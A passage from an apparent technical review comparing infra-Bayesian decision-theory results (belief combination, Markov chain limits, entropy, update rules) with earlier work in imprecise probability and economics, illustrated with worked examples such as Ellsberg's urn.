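Nearly all the other theorems have earlier counterparts when the beliefs are crisp. The rest of the follow-up post covers further ways to combine beliefs, the distance between beliefs, the long-run limit of a chain of beliefs, and entropy. Researchers in imprecise probability, information theory and convex analysis had most of these results for credal sets before 2020. The clearest advance is the theorem on chains, which Kosoy and Appel extended from finite to infinite spaces.

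### Two beliefs about the same outcomes

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.6 and another puts it between 0.5 and 0.8. An agent who knows only that one of them is right must allow for any probability from 0.3 to 0.8. An agent who trusts both can narrow the range to between 0.5 and 0.6. Kosoy and Appel call the first combination the infimum of the two beliefs and the second the supremum, because the second contains more information.

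The infimum gives each payoff function the smaller of its two values. Its set is the union of the two sets, completed as usual. The set of the supremum is their intersection, and its functional is

sup(h₁, h₂)(f) = sup { p·h₁(f₁) + (1−p)·h₂(f₂) : p·f₁ + (1−p)·f₂ ≤ f }.

This value can exceed both h₁(f) and h₂(f). Suppose the weather will be rain, snow or dry. One belief is only that rain has a probability of at least 0.3, and the other is only that snow has a probability of at least 0.4. A bet that pays 1 on either rain or snow is worth 0.3 under the first belief, 0.4 under the second and 0.7 under their supremum. The formula gives 0.7 when p = 1/2, f₁ pays 2 on rain and f₂ pays 2 on snow.

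Walley's natural extension gives the same number. Given the prices that someone has committed to pay for certain gambles, it finds the highest price those commitments imply for any other gamble. If the second belief required the chance of snow to be at least 0.8, no distribution would satisfy both beliefs and the supremum would not exist. In Walley's terms, such prices incur a sure loss, because the two bets together cost 1.1 and pay at most 1.

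Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, use intersections and closed convex hulls of unions as lattice operations on credal sets. They consider only credal sets that contain a fixed non-empty set, so no intersection is empty. Kosoy and Appel instead require every finite subfamily to have a supremum and prove that the whole family has one. For crisp beliefs, this result is the finite intersection property of compact sets.

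Beliefs with penalties follow standard rules for conjugate functions. Intersecting the regions above β₁ and β₂ gives the region above the larger of the two, so a model's penalty in the infra-Bayesian supremum is the larger of its two penalties. A similar operation in finance adds the penalties instead. If two parties divide a position f between them as well as possible, its total value is the supremum of h₁(g₁) + h₂(g₂) over all g₁ + g₂ = f. A model with penalties of 0.2 and 0.3 therefore has a penalty of 0.3 in the infra-Bayesian supremum and 0.5 after this division. For credal sets the two operations agree, because every penalty is 0 or infinite.

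### From coarse outcomes to fine ones

The pullback turns a belief about coarse outcomes into one about finer outcomes without adding information. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a wet day between 0.3 and 0.6 but says nothing about whether the wet weather would be rain or snow. Let g be the function that maps rain and snow to "wet" and dry to "dry". The pullback of h along g is

g\*(h)(f) = sup { h(f′) : f′(g(x)) ≤ f(x) for every x }.

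The pullback's value for a bet f is the highest value of any bet on wet or dry that never pays more than f. A bet on snow is worth 0, because any bet that pays on wet days also pays when it rains, and the snow bet pays nothing then. A bet on rain or snow is still worth 0.3. As a set, the pullback contains every distribution over rain, snow and dry that gives "wet" a chance between 0.3 and 0.6.

When a coherent lower prevision is already defined on a linear space of gambles that includes the constants, Walley's natural extension has exactly this formula. Pelessoni and Vicig's 2003 paper on convex previsions also contains a convex version, which allows penalties. On infinite spaces, Kosoy and Appel must also assume that g is proper, meaning that the preimage of every compact set is compact. Without this assumption, a single coarse outcome could correspond to infinitely many fine ones, with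 no basis for favoring any of them, and the pullback would lose compact almost-support. Walley's theory doesn't require compact almost-support, so it doesn't need the assumption.

The free product joins a belief about x with a belief about y without assuming anything about how x and y are related. It is the supremum of the two pullbacks, so for two probability distributions it contains every joint distribution with those marginals. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6. A bet that pays 1 when both land heads is worth 0.42 if the coins are independent. In the free product, Murphy chooses how the coins are correlated, and the bet is worth 0.3.

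For crisp beliefs the formula for the supremum becomes

(h₁ ∗ h₂)(f) = sup { h₁(φ) + h₂(ψ) : φ(x) + ψ(y) ≤ f(x, y) }.

In the example, let φ pay 1 if the first coin lands heads, and let ψ pay 0 if the second lands heads and −1 if it lands tails. Their sum never exceeds the bet's payoff and has value 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. When h₁ and h₂ are single distributions, this formula is the duality theorem for optimal transport that Leonid Kantorovich proved in the 1940s. When they are credal sets, the formula is again a natural extension.

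Unlike the direct product, the free product doesn't depend on the order of its factors. But it may not exist if λ can differ from 1. A joint measure has the same total weight as each of its marginals, so the two beliefs need minimal points with a common λ. Kosoy and Appel give the exact condition and show that it holds whenever both beliefs are homogeneous or both are 1-Lipschitz.

### Best cases instead of worst cases

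An ultradistribution values each payoff function by its best case. It has the same axioms as an infradistribution, except that the functional is convex instead of concave, and b is at most 0 in the set form. Kosoy and Appel introduce ultradistributions briefly in case a later application needs them. If an infradistribution h is crisp, the ultradistribution with the same credal set maps f to −h(−f). Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that this is the upper prevision in Walley's book. If the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, a bet that pays 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise has a lower prevision of 0.3 and an upper prevision of 0.6.

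Upper previsions are also common in finance under another name. If ℓ = −f is the loss from a position, then −h(−ℓ) = ρ(f), so a convex risk measure written as a function of losses is an ultradistribution. This holds for every C-additive h, but it can fail for other infradistributions because −h(−1) need not equal 1. For example, −h(−1) equals 2 for the earlier functional min(E_μ[f], 2·E_μ[f]).

The follow-up post's version of Markov's inequality would also be more useful for the best case. If f ≥ 0 and an event occurs only where f is at least a, then a bet that pays a on the event never pays more than f, so by monotonicity its value is at most h(f). For a crisp h, this means the lowest probability of the event is at most h(f)/a. Someone worried about a large loss would want a limit on the highest probability, and the same argument gives one for upper previsions.

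### How far apart are two beliefs?

One can compare two beliefs through the values they give to bets or through the members of their sets. For the values, Kosoy and Appel define the infra-KR distance

d(h, h′) = sup over f of |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Lip(f), ‖f‖),

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f and ‖f‖ is its largest absolute value. For two probability distributions it reduces to the Kantorovich–Rubinstein (KR) distance, which is small when a small shift of probability to nearby outcomes turns one into the other. For the sets they use the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any member of either set lies from the other set. Proposition 42 says that the two distances never differ by more than a constant factor.

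For credal sets, this follows from mathematics of the 1950s. Hans Rådström embedded compact convex sets in a normed space in 1952, and Lars Hörmander represented convex sets by their support functions in 1955. A set's support function gives the largest value that each linear functional takes on the set. The Hausdorff distance between two closed convex sets is the largest difference between their support functions over linear functionals of norm at most 1. Caprio and colleagues apply this formula to credal sets on a compact metric space. For the two forecasters who gave 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.8, the distance is 0.2 whether computed directly or from the support functions, if the distance between rain and dry is 1.

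The full proposition follows from the same formula, because the pairs (m, b) also lie in a vector space. A linear functional on this space has the form m(f) + t·b, where t is a number. For t > 0, its lowest value over an infradistribution is t·h(f/t). For t < 0, it is −∞ for every infradistribution, since b can be arbitrarily large. With g = f/t, the norm condition requires t, t·Lip(g) and t·‖g‖ all to be at most 1, so the largest permitted t is 1/max(1, Lip(g), ‖g‖). Multiplying |h(g) − h′(g)| by this t gives the expression in Kosoy and Appel's definition. So the infra-KR distance equals the Hausdorff distance if the distance between two pairs is the KR distance between their measures plus the difference in b. Other usual ways of combining the two parts change the result by at most a constant factor.

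The outlying model in the first rain example shows how this works with penalties. It has a 0.1 chance of rain and a penalty of 0.25. Adding it lowers the value of a large bet that pays s on rain by 0.2s − 0.25, or 0.2 − 0.25/s per unit of stake, which approaches 0.2 as s grows. The outlier's distance from the original set is also 0.2, because upper completion has already added the pair with a 0.3 chance of rain and the same penalty, b = 0.25.

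Kosoy and Appel also prove that the space of infradistributions is complete, characterise its compact subsets, and show that its topology doesn't depend on the choice of complete metric for the outcomes. For crisp beliefs on a compact space, completeness and compactness follow from textbook facts about Hausdorff distance, as Caprio and colleagues show. General infradistributions take more work because upper completion makes their sets unbounded. Kosoy and Appel therefore need an extra condition for compactness that limits how much the distance can change when one discards all pairs with a very large b.

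### Where a chain of beliefs settles

In a Markov chain, the current state determines the probabilities of the next state. In an imprecise Markov chain it determines a credal set K(x) instead. If h is the belief about today's state, the belief about tomorrow's is

f ↦ h(x ↦ K(x)(f)),

which is the semidirect product projected to its second coordinate. A belief is stationary if this step leaves it unchanged.

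Suppose the chance of rain is between 0.5 and 0.8 after a wet day and between 0.2 and 0.4 after a dry one. If today's lowest chance of rain is p, tomorrow's is 0.5p + 0.2(1−p), which equals p when p is 2/7, or about 0.286. The highest chance settles at 2/3 in the same way. If we start from complete ignorance, the range is 0.2 to 0.8 after one day, 0.26 to 0.72 after two and about 0.28 to 0.69 after three. Any other starting belief leads to the same limit.

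Theorem 3 of the follow-up post gives a general condition for this. Suppose that no two states are more than 1 apart, and that for some c < 1 the Hausdorff distance between K(x) and K(x′) is at most c times the distance between x and x′. Then there is exactly one stationary crisp belief, and repeated steps converge to it from every crisp belief. In the weather example, c = 0.4. The proof uses Banach's fixed point theorem. If f has Lipschitz constant 1, then x ↦ K(x)(f) has Lipschitz constant at most c, so each step multiplies the distance between two beliefs by at most c.

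For finitely many states, this line of research began in the early 1980s, when Darald Hartfiel and Eugene Seneta studied what they called Markov set-chains. *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (de Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur, 2008) restates Hartfiel's strongest general convergence result. The result concerns a compact set of transition matrices, any of which may apply at each step. If, for some m, every product of m of these matrices gives any two starting states overlapping distributions, then the sets of possible distributions converge to the same limit from every compact starting set.

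De Cooman and colleagues weaken this condition. They require a class of states that remain possible from every starting state after any sufficiently large number of steps. From each state outside the class, the lowest probability of being inside it must also become positive after some number of steps. One of their examples is a cycle between two states, a and b, contaminated with a small probability ε that anything may happen. The limit is complete ignorance, whatever the starting belief. Hartfiel's condition fails because the pure cycle is still one of the permitted matrices, and under it a chain started in a and a chain started in b are never in the same state at the same time.

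Theorem 3 does cover this example. With ε = 0.1, the probability that the next state is a lies between 0 and 0.1 from a, and between 0.9 and 1 from b, so the Hausdorff distance and c are both 0.9. Hartfiel requires every distribution from one state to overlap with every distribution from another, whereas Theorem 3 only requires each to overlap with at least one. Hartfiel's stronger requirement also implies more. According to *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* (2016), if his coefficient is below 1, every subset of the chains also converges to a unique limit. That is false here, because the pure cycle on its own does not converge.

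The closest predecessor is a criterion in Škulj and Hable's *Coefficients of ergodicity for Markov chains with uncertain parameters* (2013), based on a metric between imprecise probabilities. They prove that it is necessary and sufficient for convergence in the most commonly used class of imprecise Markov chains. Kosoy and Appel allow the condition in Theorem 3 to hold after several steps instead of one, which makes it necessary on a finite space too. If a chain's limit doesn't depend on its starting state, the credal sets reached from different states converge to that limit, so the distances between them eventually fall below 1. Theorem 3 therefore does not prove convergence for any finite chains beyond those already known to converge.

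It does add infinite spaces. Suppose a factory replaces a machine each day with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and the state is the machine's age in days. The finite theorems do not apply to this chain because the age has no upper limit. If any two different ages are at distance 1, then c = 0.9, because the distributions for tomorrow's age overlap by at least 0.1, the minimum probability of replacement. In the stationary belief, the probability that the machine is at least k days old lies between 0.7^k and 0.9^k, which is about 0.03 to 0.35 for ten days.

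The assumption that distances are at most 1 excludes some ordinary Markov chains. Kosoy and Appel remark that one can always choose such a metric without changing the topology, but the chain may not satisfy the contraction condition under the new metric. For example, consider a number that halves each day and then receives normally distributed noise. This chain has a unique stationary distribution, but the further away it starts, the longer it takes to settle, without limit. Under Theorem 3, any two starting points would lead to beliefs within c^n of each other after n steps, however far apart the points were, so no bounded metric can make this chain satisfy the condition.

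Caprio and colleagues later ran into the same difficulty. They prove a continuous-time counterpart of Theorem 3 for compact spaces, and say that non-compact ones would require control of moments and tightness. In Theorem 3, tightness follows from the definition of an infrakernel, and moments need no control because the metric is bounded. Caprio and colleagues also have a fixed point theorem for complete separable spaces, but they assume that the map on credal sets contracts distances, whereas Kosoy and Appel derive this from a condition on K.

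### Entropy as the value of a coding game

The entropy of a probability distribution μ on finitely many outcomes is H(μ) = −Σ μ(x)·ln μ(x). It measures the average length of the message needed to report an outcome with the best possible code. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A code designed for another distribution q has average length H(μ, q) = −Σ μ(x)·ln q(x), which is never below H(μ).

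Now suppose that the sender knows only a credal set. The sender picks a code and Murphy then picks the distribution that makes the average message longest. By Proposition 53, the entropy of a crisp infradistribution is the value of this game, and also the largest entropy of any distribution in the set:

min over q of max over μ of H(μ, q) = max over μ of H(μ).

If a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.6 and 0.9, its entropy is largest at 0.6, where it is about 0.673 nats, and falls throughout the range to 0.325 at 0.9. The best code is the one designed for 0.6, which uses 0.511 nats for heads and 0.916 for tails. Tails takes more nats, so Murphy makes tails as likely as possible, and the average code length is again 0.673. The table compares this code with three others.

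| Chance of heads the code is designed for | Cost of heads | Cost of tails | Worst average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.673 |
| 0.75 | 0.288 | 1.386 | 0.727 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.984 |

Flemming Topsøe had published the equality by 1979. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, describe the same coding game and state the result for closed convex sets of distributions. They remark that the result had attracted little attention and trace it to Walley's 1991 book, which Kosoy and Appel recommend.

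Kosoy and Appel define entropy for every infradistribution, not only for credal sets. Their general formula takes the largest value of λ·H(μ) over the minimal points with λ + b = 1. Other minimal points do not affect the result, so Kosoy and Appel regard it as meaningful mainly for cohomogeneous beliefs, which have no such points.

Grünwald and Dawid's main theorem, which replaces message length with an arbitrary loss function under regularity conditions, covers even the cohomogeneous case. Adding one state with the missing weight 1 − λ turns a cohomogeneous belief into a credal set (see the earlier section on minimal points). If the loss is message length in the original states and zero in the added one, the expected loss under the best code for μ is λ·H(μ), and their theorem gives Kosoy and Appel's formula.

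Kosoy and Appel also prove that the entropy of a direct product of two crisp beliefs is the sum of their entropies, even though the product depends on their order. This follows from the chain rule for ordinary entropy, which states that the entropy of a joint distribution is the entropy of the first outcome plus the expected entropy of the second given the first. Neither part can exceed the largest entropy in its own credal set, and Murphy reaches both limits by making the outcomes independent and giving each its highest-entropy distribution. Two coins like the one above therefore have a joint entropy of about 1.346 nats.

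### The grades

| Result | Nearest predecessor | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Infimum and supremum | hulls of unions and intersections of credal sets; rules for conjugate functions | same theorem if crisp, otherwise special case |
| Pullback | Walley's natural extension | same theorem if crisp, otherwise generalisation |
| Free product | Kantorovich duality; natural extension | generalisation |
| Ultradistributions | Walley's upper previsions; risk measures as functions of losses | same theorem if C-additive, otherwise generalisation |
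| Infra-KR and Hausdorff distance | Rådström's and Hörmander's work on convex sets | special case |
| Stationary belief of a contracting chain | Hartfiel; de Cooman and colleagues; Škulj and Hable | generalisation |
| Entropy and the coding game | Topsøe; Grünwald and Dawid | same theorem if crisp, special case if cohomogeneous |

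## Was the infra-Bayesian update rule new?

Kosoy and Appel's update rule ranks options in exactly the same way as a rule that economists had published by 1993. In their first technical post, Kosoy and Appel name a dynamically consistent update rule as one of their main innovations. A rule is dynamically consistent if an agent that makes a plan still wants to follow it after learning something and choosing again. Kosoy and Appel obtain this consistency with the numbers λ and b. The economists stated the same rule without these numbers, but they had no comparable description of the beliefs it produces.

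### Filling in the payoff off the event

Suppose an agent with belief h learns that an event E has happened. It now has to value payoff functions on E alone, but h only values payoff functions on the whole space. Kosoy and Appel fill the gap with an off-event payoff g. Write [f, g] for the payoff function that equals f on E and g elsewhere. The agent takes h([f, g]), subtracts the value at f = 0 and divides by the range between f = 0 and f = 1:

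(h | E, g)(f) = { h([f, g]) − h([0, g]) } / { h([1, g]) − h([0, g]) }.

The subtraction and the division restore the normalisation. They don't change which payoff functions rank above which.

For a single distribution μ, the expected payoff is the sum of a part from E and a part from outside E. The part from outside E is the same in all four terms, so g cancels and the ordinary conditional expectation remains. With a set of distributions, Murphy picks one for the whole of [f, g], so changing g can change Murphy's choice and therefore even the weights on outcomes inside E.

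In the set form, the update restricts m to E in each pair (m, b) and adds to b the part of the expected payoff under m that comes from outside E, as in the coin example with COPY and REVERSE HEADS. The agent then normalises the pairs as before.

Because h is defined only for continuous payoff functions, and [f, g] may jump at the edge of E, Kosoy and Appel also define a smoother version of it. Let L(x), which must be continuous in x, be the probability that outcome x would have produced the observation. The agent then uses L·f + (1−L)·g instead of [f, g]. The continuity problem does not arise when there are finitely many outcomes.

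### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's three-colour urn, from 1961, is the standard test for such rules. One third of the balls are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Red therefore has probability 1/3, black has some probability p between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has probability 2/3 − p. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent that it is not yellow.

If yellow pays g, then

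h([f, g]) = ⅓·f_R + ⅔·min(f_B, g),

because Murphy gives all the uncertain probability to whichever of black and yellow pays less. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the updates are as follows.

| Update | Value of f after "not yellow" | Bet of 1 on red | Bet of 1 on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | f_R | 1 | 0 |
| g = 1/2 | ½·f_R + min(f_B, ½) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| g = 1 | ⅓·f_R + ⅔·f_B | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| every distribution separately | lowest r·f_R + (1−r)·f_B for r from 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

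The agent is certain of red when g = 0, and assigns probability 1/3 to red and 2/3 to black when g = 1. The g = 1 answer is the maximum-likelihood one, which keeps only the distribution that made the observation most probable, here the one with no yellow balls.

Before the draw, the agent's preference depends on what the bets pay if the ball is yellow. If yellow pays 0, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0. If yellow pays 1, the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black is worth 2/3, because it pays on every ball that isn't red. If yellow pays 1/2, both bets are worth 1/3. The first three rows of the table match these preferences. Updating every distribution separately favours red in all three cases, so an agent that planned to bet on black would switch to red on hearing "not yellow".

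This consistency requires g to be the payoff the agent would have received. An agent that always uses g = 0 also abandons its bet on black when yellow pays 1.

The case g = 1/2 produces a belief that no credal set represents. One can write it as

min(½·f_R + f_B, ½·f_R + ½).

Under a credal set, doubling every payoff doubles the value. Here, a bet that pays 1/2 on black and a bet that pays 1 on black are both worth 1/2. Rescaling the values doesn't help, because no credal set produces this ranking of bets. The agent is indifferent between either bet and a sure 1/3, but under a credal set, if 1 on black is worth the same as a sure 1/3, then 1/2 on black must be worth the same as a sure 1/6.

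Penalties don't help either, because under a convex risk measure, two equally good positions stay equally good when we add the same sure amount to both. But if we add 0.1 to the bet of 1/2 on black and to the sure 1/3, the first is worth 0.55 and the second 0.65.

Two a-measures are enough. The first comes from p = 2/3 and has weight 1/2 on red and 1 on black, for a total weight of 3/2, with b = 0. The second comes from p = 0 and has weight 1/2 on red and none on black, for a total weight of 1/2, with b = 1/2. Yellow is common when there are no black balls, so the agent expected a substantial payoff from it, which b = 1/2 represents.

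### Repeated updates, mixtures and semidirect products

By Proposition 15 of the first technical post, learning E with off-event payoff g and then F with off-event payoff g′ gives the same result as learning both at once. The single update uses g off E, and g′ on the part of E outside F. When g and g′ are the same, the order of the observations does not matter. The proof is short because both methods evaluate h on the same completed payoff function, and the intermediate rescaling cancels.

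Theorem 6 concerns an agent that gives probabilities ζ_i to several infradistributions h_i and values f at the average of the h_i(f). Let s_i be the range h_i([1, g]) − h_i([0, g]). Updating this average gives the same result as updating each h_i separately and averaging the results with weights proportional to ζ_i·s_i. When each h_i is a single distribution, s_i is its probability of E and the theorem is Bayes' rule. The general proof takes two lines. The difference h_i([f, g]) − h_i([0, g]) equals s_i times the updated value of f, and summing over i with weights ζ_i gives the result.

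In general, as Kosoy and Appel point out, s_i measures how much is at stake on E according to h_i, and it depends on g. For example, suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to Ellsberg's urn and 1/2 to an urn with equal numbers of each colour. After the agent learns that the ball drawn is not yellow, s is 2/3 for the second urn whatever g is. For Ellsberg's urn, s is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 when g is 0, 1/2 or 1 respectively, so the probability of that urn becomes 1/3, 1/2 or 3/5.

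If s_i = 0, nothing that happens on E matters in the worst case, and h_i drops out of the average. If there is only one infradistribution, the update then fails. Whether it fails can depend on g. For example, updating on the ball from Ellsberg's urn being black fails with g = 0, because Murphy can choose an urn without black balls, but succeeds with g = 1, where the range is 2/3.

The infra-disintegration theorem in the follow-up post applies to a belief that already has the form h⋉K. An update of it is again a semidirect product, of an updated h with an updated K. For each x, write s(x) for the range of K(x). By the definition of the update,

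K(x)([f, g]) = K(x)([0, g]) + s(x)·(K(x) | E, g)(f).

The agent therefore updates each K(x) first. It then updates h as if x had produced the observation with probability s(x), and uses the term K(x)([0, g]) to set the off-event payoff for x. If s(x) can exceed 1, s needs rescaling. The updated K(x) may change abruptly where s(x) falls to 0. The move to Polish spaces helps because the updated belief can be defined on the set where the likelihood is positive, even if that set isn't closed.

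One use of the update rule is applying Bayes' rule with an uncertain prior. Suppose the chance that a patient is ill lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and a test is positive with probability 0.8 for ill patients and 0.2 for healthy ones. The agent receives a payoff of g = 1 if the test is negative, but it comes back positive. The prior of 0.4 gives weights of 0.727 on ill and 0.273 on healthy, with b = 0. The prior of 0.1 gives weights of 0.182 and 0.409, with b = 0.409. A bet that pays 1 if the patient is ill is now worth 0.591, its value under the prior of 0.1. If we updated each prior separately, it would be worth only 0.308. The low prior made a negative test more likely, so the agent had expected to receive the payoff of 1 more often, and b accounts for this.

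### The same ranking in 1993

In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler update preferences on an event E by fixing an act g outside E. After E, the agent prefers f to f′ if it previously preferred f on E with g elsewhere to f′ on E with g elsewhere. In the notation above, f ranks above f′ exactly when h([f, g]) > h([f′, g]). The infra-Bayesian update subtracts a constant from these values and divides by a positive number, so it gives the same ranking for every h, E and g.

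Mark Machina had proposed the idea in 1989 for lotteries with known probabilities, and he and Schmeidler adapted it to uncertain events in 1992. In their version, the fixed act is the plan the agent chose before the event, which is also the g that an infra-Bayesian agent needs for dynamic consistency.

Kosoy later acknowledged, in a reply to a reader, that the correct update rule already appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's paper. She wrote that the paper expresses the rule as a ranking of actions, without a-measures or functionals, and that the result is equivalent. She now saw the main novelty as combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning. Under the grades used in this report, the ranking of actions counts as "same theorem".

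Gilboa and Schmeidler nevertheless concentrated on two choices of g. According to Wang (2003), they showed that if preferences follow Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility before and after the update, g must assign either the highest or the lowest possible payoff to the event that did not happen. Choquet expected utility replaces the probability with a set function that need not be additive. When this function is what economists call convex, Choquet expected utility equals a worst case over a credal set, as in Ellsberg's urn. The belief produced by g = 1/2 isn't of this kind, so the urn illustrates their theorem.

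The highest payoff leads to maximum-likelihood updating, which in this setting coincides with the Dempster–Shafer rule from statistics. The main alternative is to update every distribution, a rule that *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) derives from axioms. *An Experimental Study of Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues, 1999) used Ellsberg's framework to test which rule better describes how people update.

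The match between g = 1 and maximum likelihood does not extend to all credal sets. Suppose one model gives three outcomes the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The agent can bet on the first or second outcome, and the third pays 1 under either bet. It prefers to bet on the second, which has a worst case of 0.5 against 0.3. The agent then learns that the third outcome did not happen. Maximum likelihood keeps only the first model and values the bets at 0.556 and 0.444, so the agent now prefers the first. The infra-Bayesian update also keeps the second model, with λ = 0.889 and b = 0.111, and values the bets at 0.222 and 0.444, so the agent still prefers the second.

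### Hanany and Klibanoff's alternative

Economists who wanted an agent to keep a credal set after updating could not also require the update to preserve the agent's whole ranking of payoff functions. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) requires only that the payoff function the agent chose before the event remain the best feasible one afterwards, so the order of the others may change. Its update rules apply Bayes' rule to some of the distributions in the original set, selected so that the chosen payoff function stays optimal.

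The urn with g = 1/2 shows the difference. Suppose the agent can choose a bet on red, a bet on black or any mixture of the two. The best choice before the draw is the equal mixture, which pays 1/2 on every colour. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule that keeps the most ambiguity retains every distribution, with the probability of red ranging from 1/3 to 1. The equal mixture is still best, with a value of 1/2, but the bet on red is now worth 1/3 and the bet on black 0, although the agent was indifferent between them before. Under the infra-Bayesian update, the mixture is worth 3/4 and each bet is worth 1/2.

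Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule that always returns a credal set can preserve the whole ranking. When only two colours remain, the value of every bet that pays more on black than on red is its expectation under the same distribution in the credal set, the one that gives black the lowest probability. Under the original belief, the value of these bets has a kink. If yellow pays 1/2, raising the payoff on black from 0 to 1/2 increases the value, but raising it from 1/2 to 1 adds nothing.

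They also prove that a rule of this type must depend on which other options were feasible. In their urn, with the colours renamed to match the one above, black has a probability between 1/4 and 5/12. Suppose the agent can bet on red or on black. If yellow pays 0, their rules allow any range for the probability of red that lies within [1/2, 4/7]. If yellow pays 1, the range must lie within [4/9, 1/2]. Adding a third option that pays 19/36 on both red and black narrows the first interval to [19/36, 4/7] and the second to [4/9, 17/36], so the rules no longer allow a red probability of 1/2 in either case.

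The infra-Bayesian update needs only g. For payoffs between 0 and 1, it gives red a probability of 4/7 when yellow pays 0 and 4/9 when yellow pays 1, with or without the third option. Both numbers lie at an end of the range Hanany and Klibanoff allow, so the two approaches agree on these problems. They also agree on rectangular credal sets if the agent observes the outcome of the first stage. In that case, the ranking does not depend on g, and Hanany and Klibanoff's most ambiguous rules reduce to updating every distribution.

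All these rules give up consequentialism, the principle that payoffs in branches that did not happen should no longer matter. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that consequentialism would rule out Ellsberg's pattern of choices in the urn. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it faces the same two bets whether yellow would have paid 0 or 1, so a consequentialist must choose the same colour in both cases.

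### Was the closure known?

According to Proposition 13 of the first technical post, bounded infradistributions are closed under updating, meaning that updating one gives another bounded infradistribution unless the update fails. Mixing f with f′ also mixes [f, g] with [f′, g], so updating preserves concavity. It also preserves monotonicity and the Lipschitz condition, and the update formula normalises the result.

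Most of the smaller classes from the follow-up post are not closed under the update. The urn starts out crisp, but after updating with g = 1/2 it is not even C-additive. The update preserves homogeneity when g = 0, because no payoff moves into b, and cohomogeneity when g = 1. Even with g = 0, the urn doesn't stay crisp if payoffs can be negative. The updated value is then f_R + 2·min(f_B, 0), so the agent ignores gains on black but not losses.

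Economists had asked about closure long before. Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty Aversion and Dynamic Consistency*, applied Machina's proposal to Schmeidler's model. They found that updated preferences may violate Schmeidler's axioms, but that uncertainty-averse preferences remain uncertainty averse after updating. Uncertainty aversion means that a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either, and this property of a ranking corresponds to concavity. Their result about uncertainty aversion is the closest earlier statement found in a search. It contains the main idea of Proposition 13, but it concerns only the ranking and does not describe the updated beliefs by a set.

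A year later, Eichberger and Grant (1997), in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences with Quadratic Beliefs*, characterised a family of preferences that is closed under Machina's updates and allows Ellsberg's choices.

Hanany and Klibanoff explicitly require closure in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2008), a working paper published in a journal the following year. They write Machina and Schmeidler's rule as V([f, g]), where V is the original functional. They observe that the rule is dynamically consistent but takes variational preferences, the economists' version of C-additive beliefs, out of their class. They therefore reject it and look for other rules, whereas Kosoy and Appel keep the rule and enlarge the class.

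Hanany and Klibanoff raise a further objection for the smooth ambiguity model, in which the agent gives probabilities to several distributions and averages a concave function of their expected payoffs. The probabilities describe the agent's beliefs, and the concave function describes its attitude to ambiguity. After the Machina–Schmeidler update, one can no longer separate the two. Hanany and Klibanoff's replacement changes only the probabilities, but the new probabilities still depend on the plan. In one numerical version of the urn, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.417 to the composition with few black balls. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule gives 0.459 if the agent had bet on red with yellow paying 0, and 0.376 if it had bet on black with yellow paying 1.

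The objection applies to a-measures as well. In the urn with g = 1/2, the constant b = 1/2 comes from what the agent would have earned on yellow, so the updated infradistribution depends on the agent's stakes as well as on the urn. Kosoy and Appel accept this, and call s a measure of how much the agent cares about the event. This dependence does no harm if the agent only has to act, but it matters if someone wants to infer what the agent believes about the urn, because two agents with the same evidence and initial credal set can end up with different infradistributions.

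A-measures thus give an explicit formula for the updated set, within a class that is closed under updating. Economists already had a dual representation for a wider class. Hanany and Klibanoff cite a result that, under some technical conditions, any uncertainty-averse V is a minimum over distributions Q of G(E_Q[f], Q), where G increases with the expected payoff. For an infradistribution, G(t, Q) is the lowest λt + b over the pairs in the set with distribution Q. The a-measure representation is therefore a special case of this result. But the search found no earlier version of the formula that turns one set of pairs into the next, so that formula gets the grade "no counterpart found".

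### Did the theory need an update rule?

A commenter described infra-Bayesianism as a generalisation of imprecise probability that needed a good update rule to give guarantees in worlds too complex to compute. Kosoy replied that she wasn't sure the rule was necessary. She said a nice update rule was welcome, but nice learning algorithms seemed more important in practice.

Dynamic consistency gives some support to her doubt. An agent can compute the best plan at the start, using the original h, and follow it without ever updating. A dynamically consistent update leads to the same choices, so it can make them easier to compute but cannot improve them. Even this benefit is limited, because the agent must know g, which requires having already decided what it would do in the branches that did not happen.

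The closure also matters less if the learning algorithms use only credal sets. In the same reply, Kosoy reported that her first results on learning pointed to affine infradistributions, an even narrower class than crisp infradistributions. She left open which class the theory ultimately needs, because cohomogeneous beliefs seemed to work better in other parts of it.

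## What in infra-Bayesianism appears to be new?

Three parts of infra-Bayesianism appear to be new: its treatment of environments that react to an agent's policy, its guarantees for learning unknown credal sets when there are infinitely many options, and its account of an agent as part of the physical world. Their grade is "no counterpart found", based on a search of convex analysis, mathematical finance, the economics of ambiguity, imprecise probability and learning theory. The evidence is weakest in learning theory, where several comparisons come from the infra-Bayesian papers' own discussions of related work. The formula for updating a set of a-measures also appears to be new, as does the formula for composing beliefs with λ ≤ 1 on infinite spaces.

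### Beliefs that depend on the agent's policy

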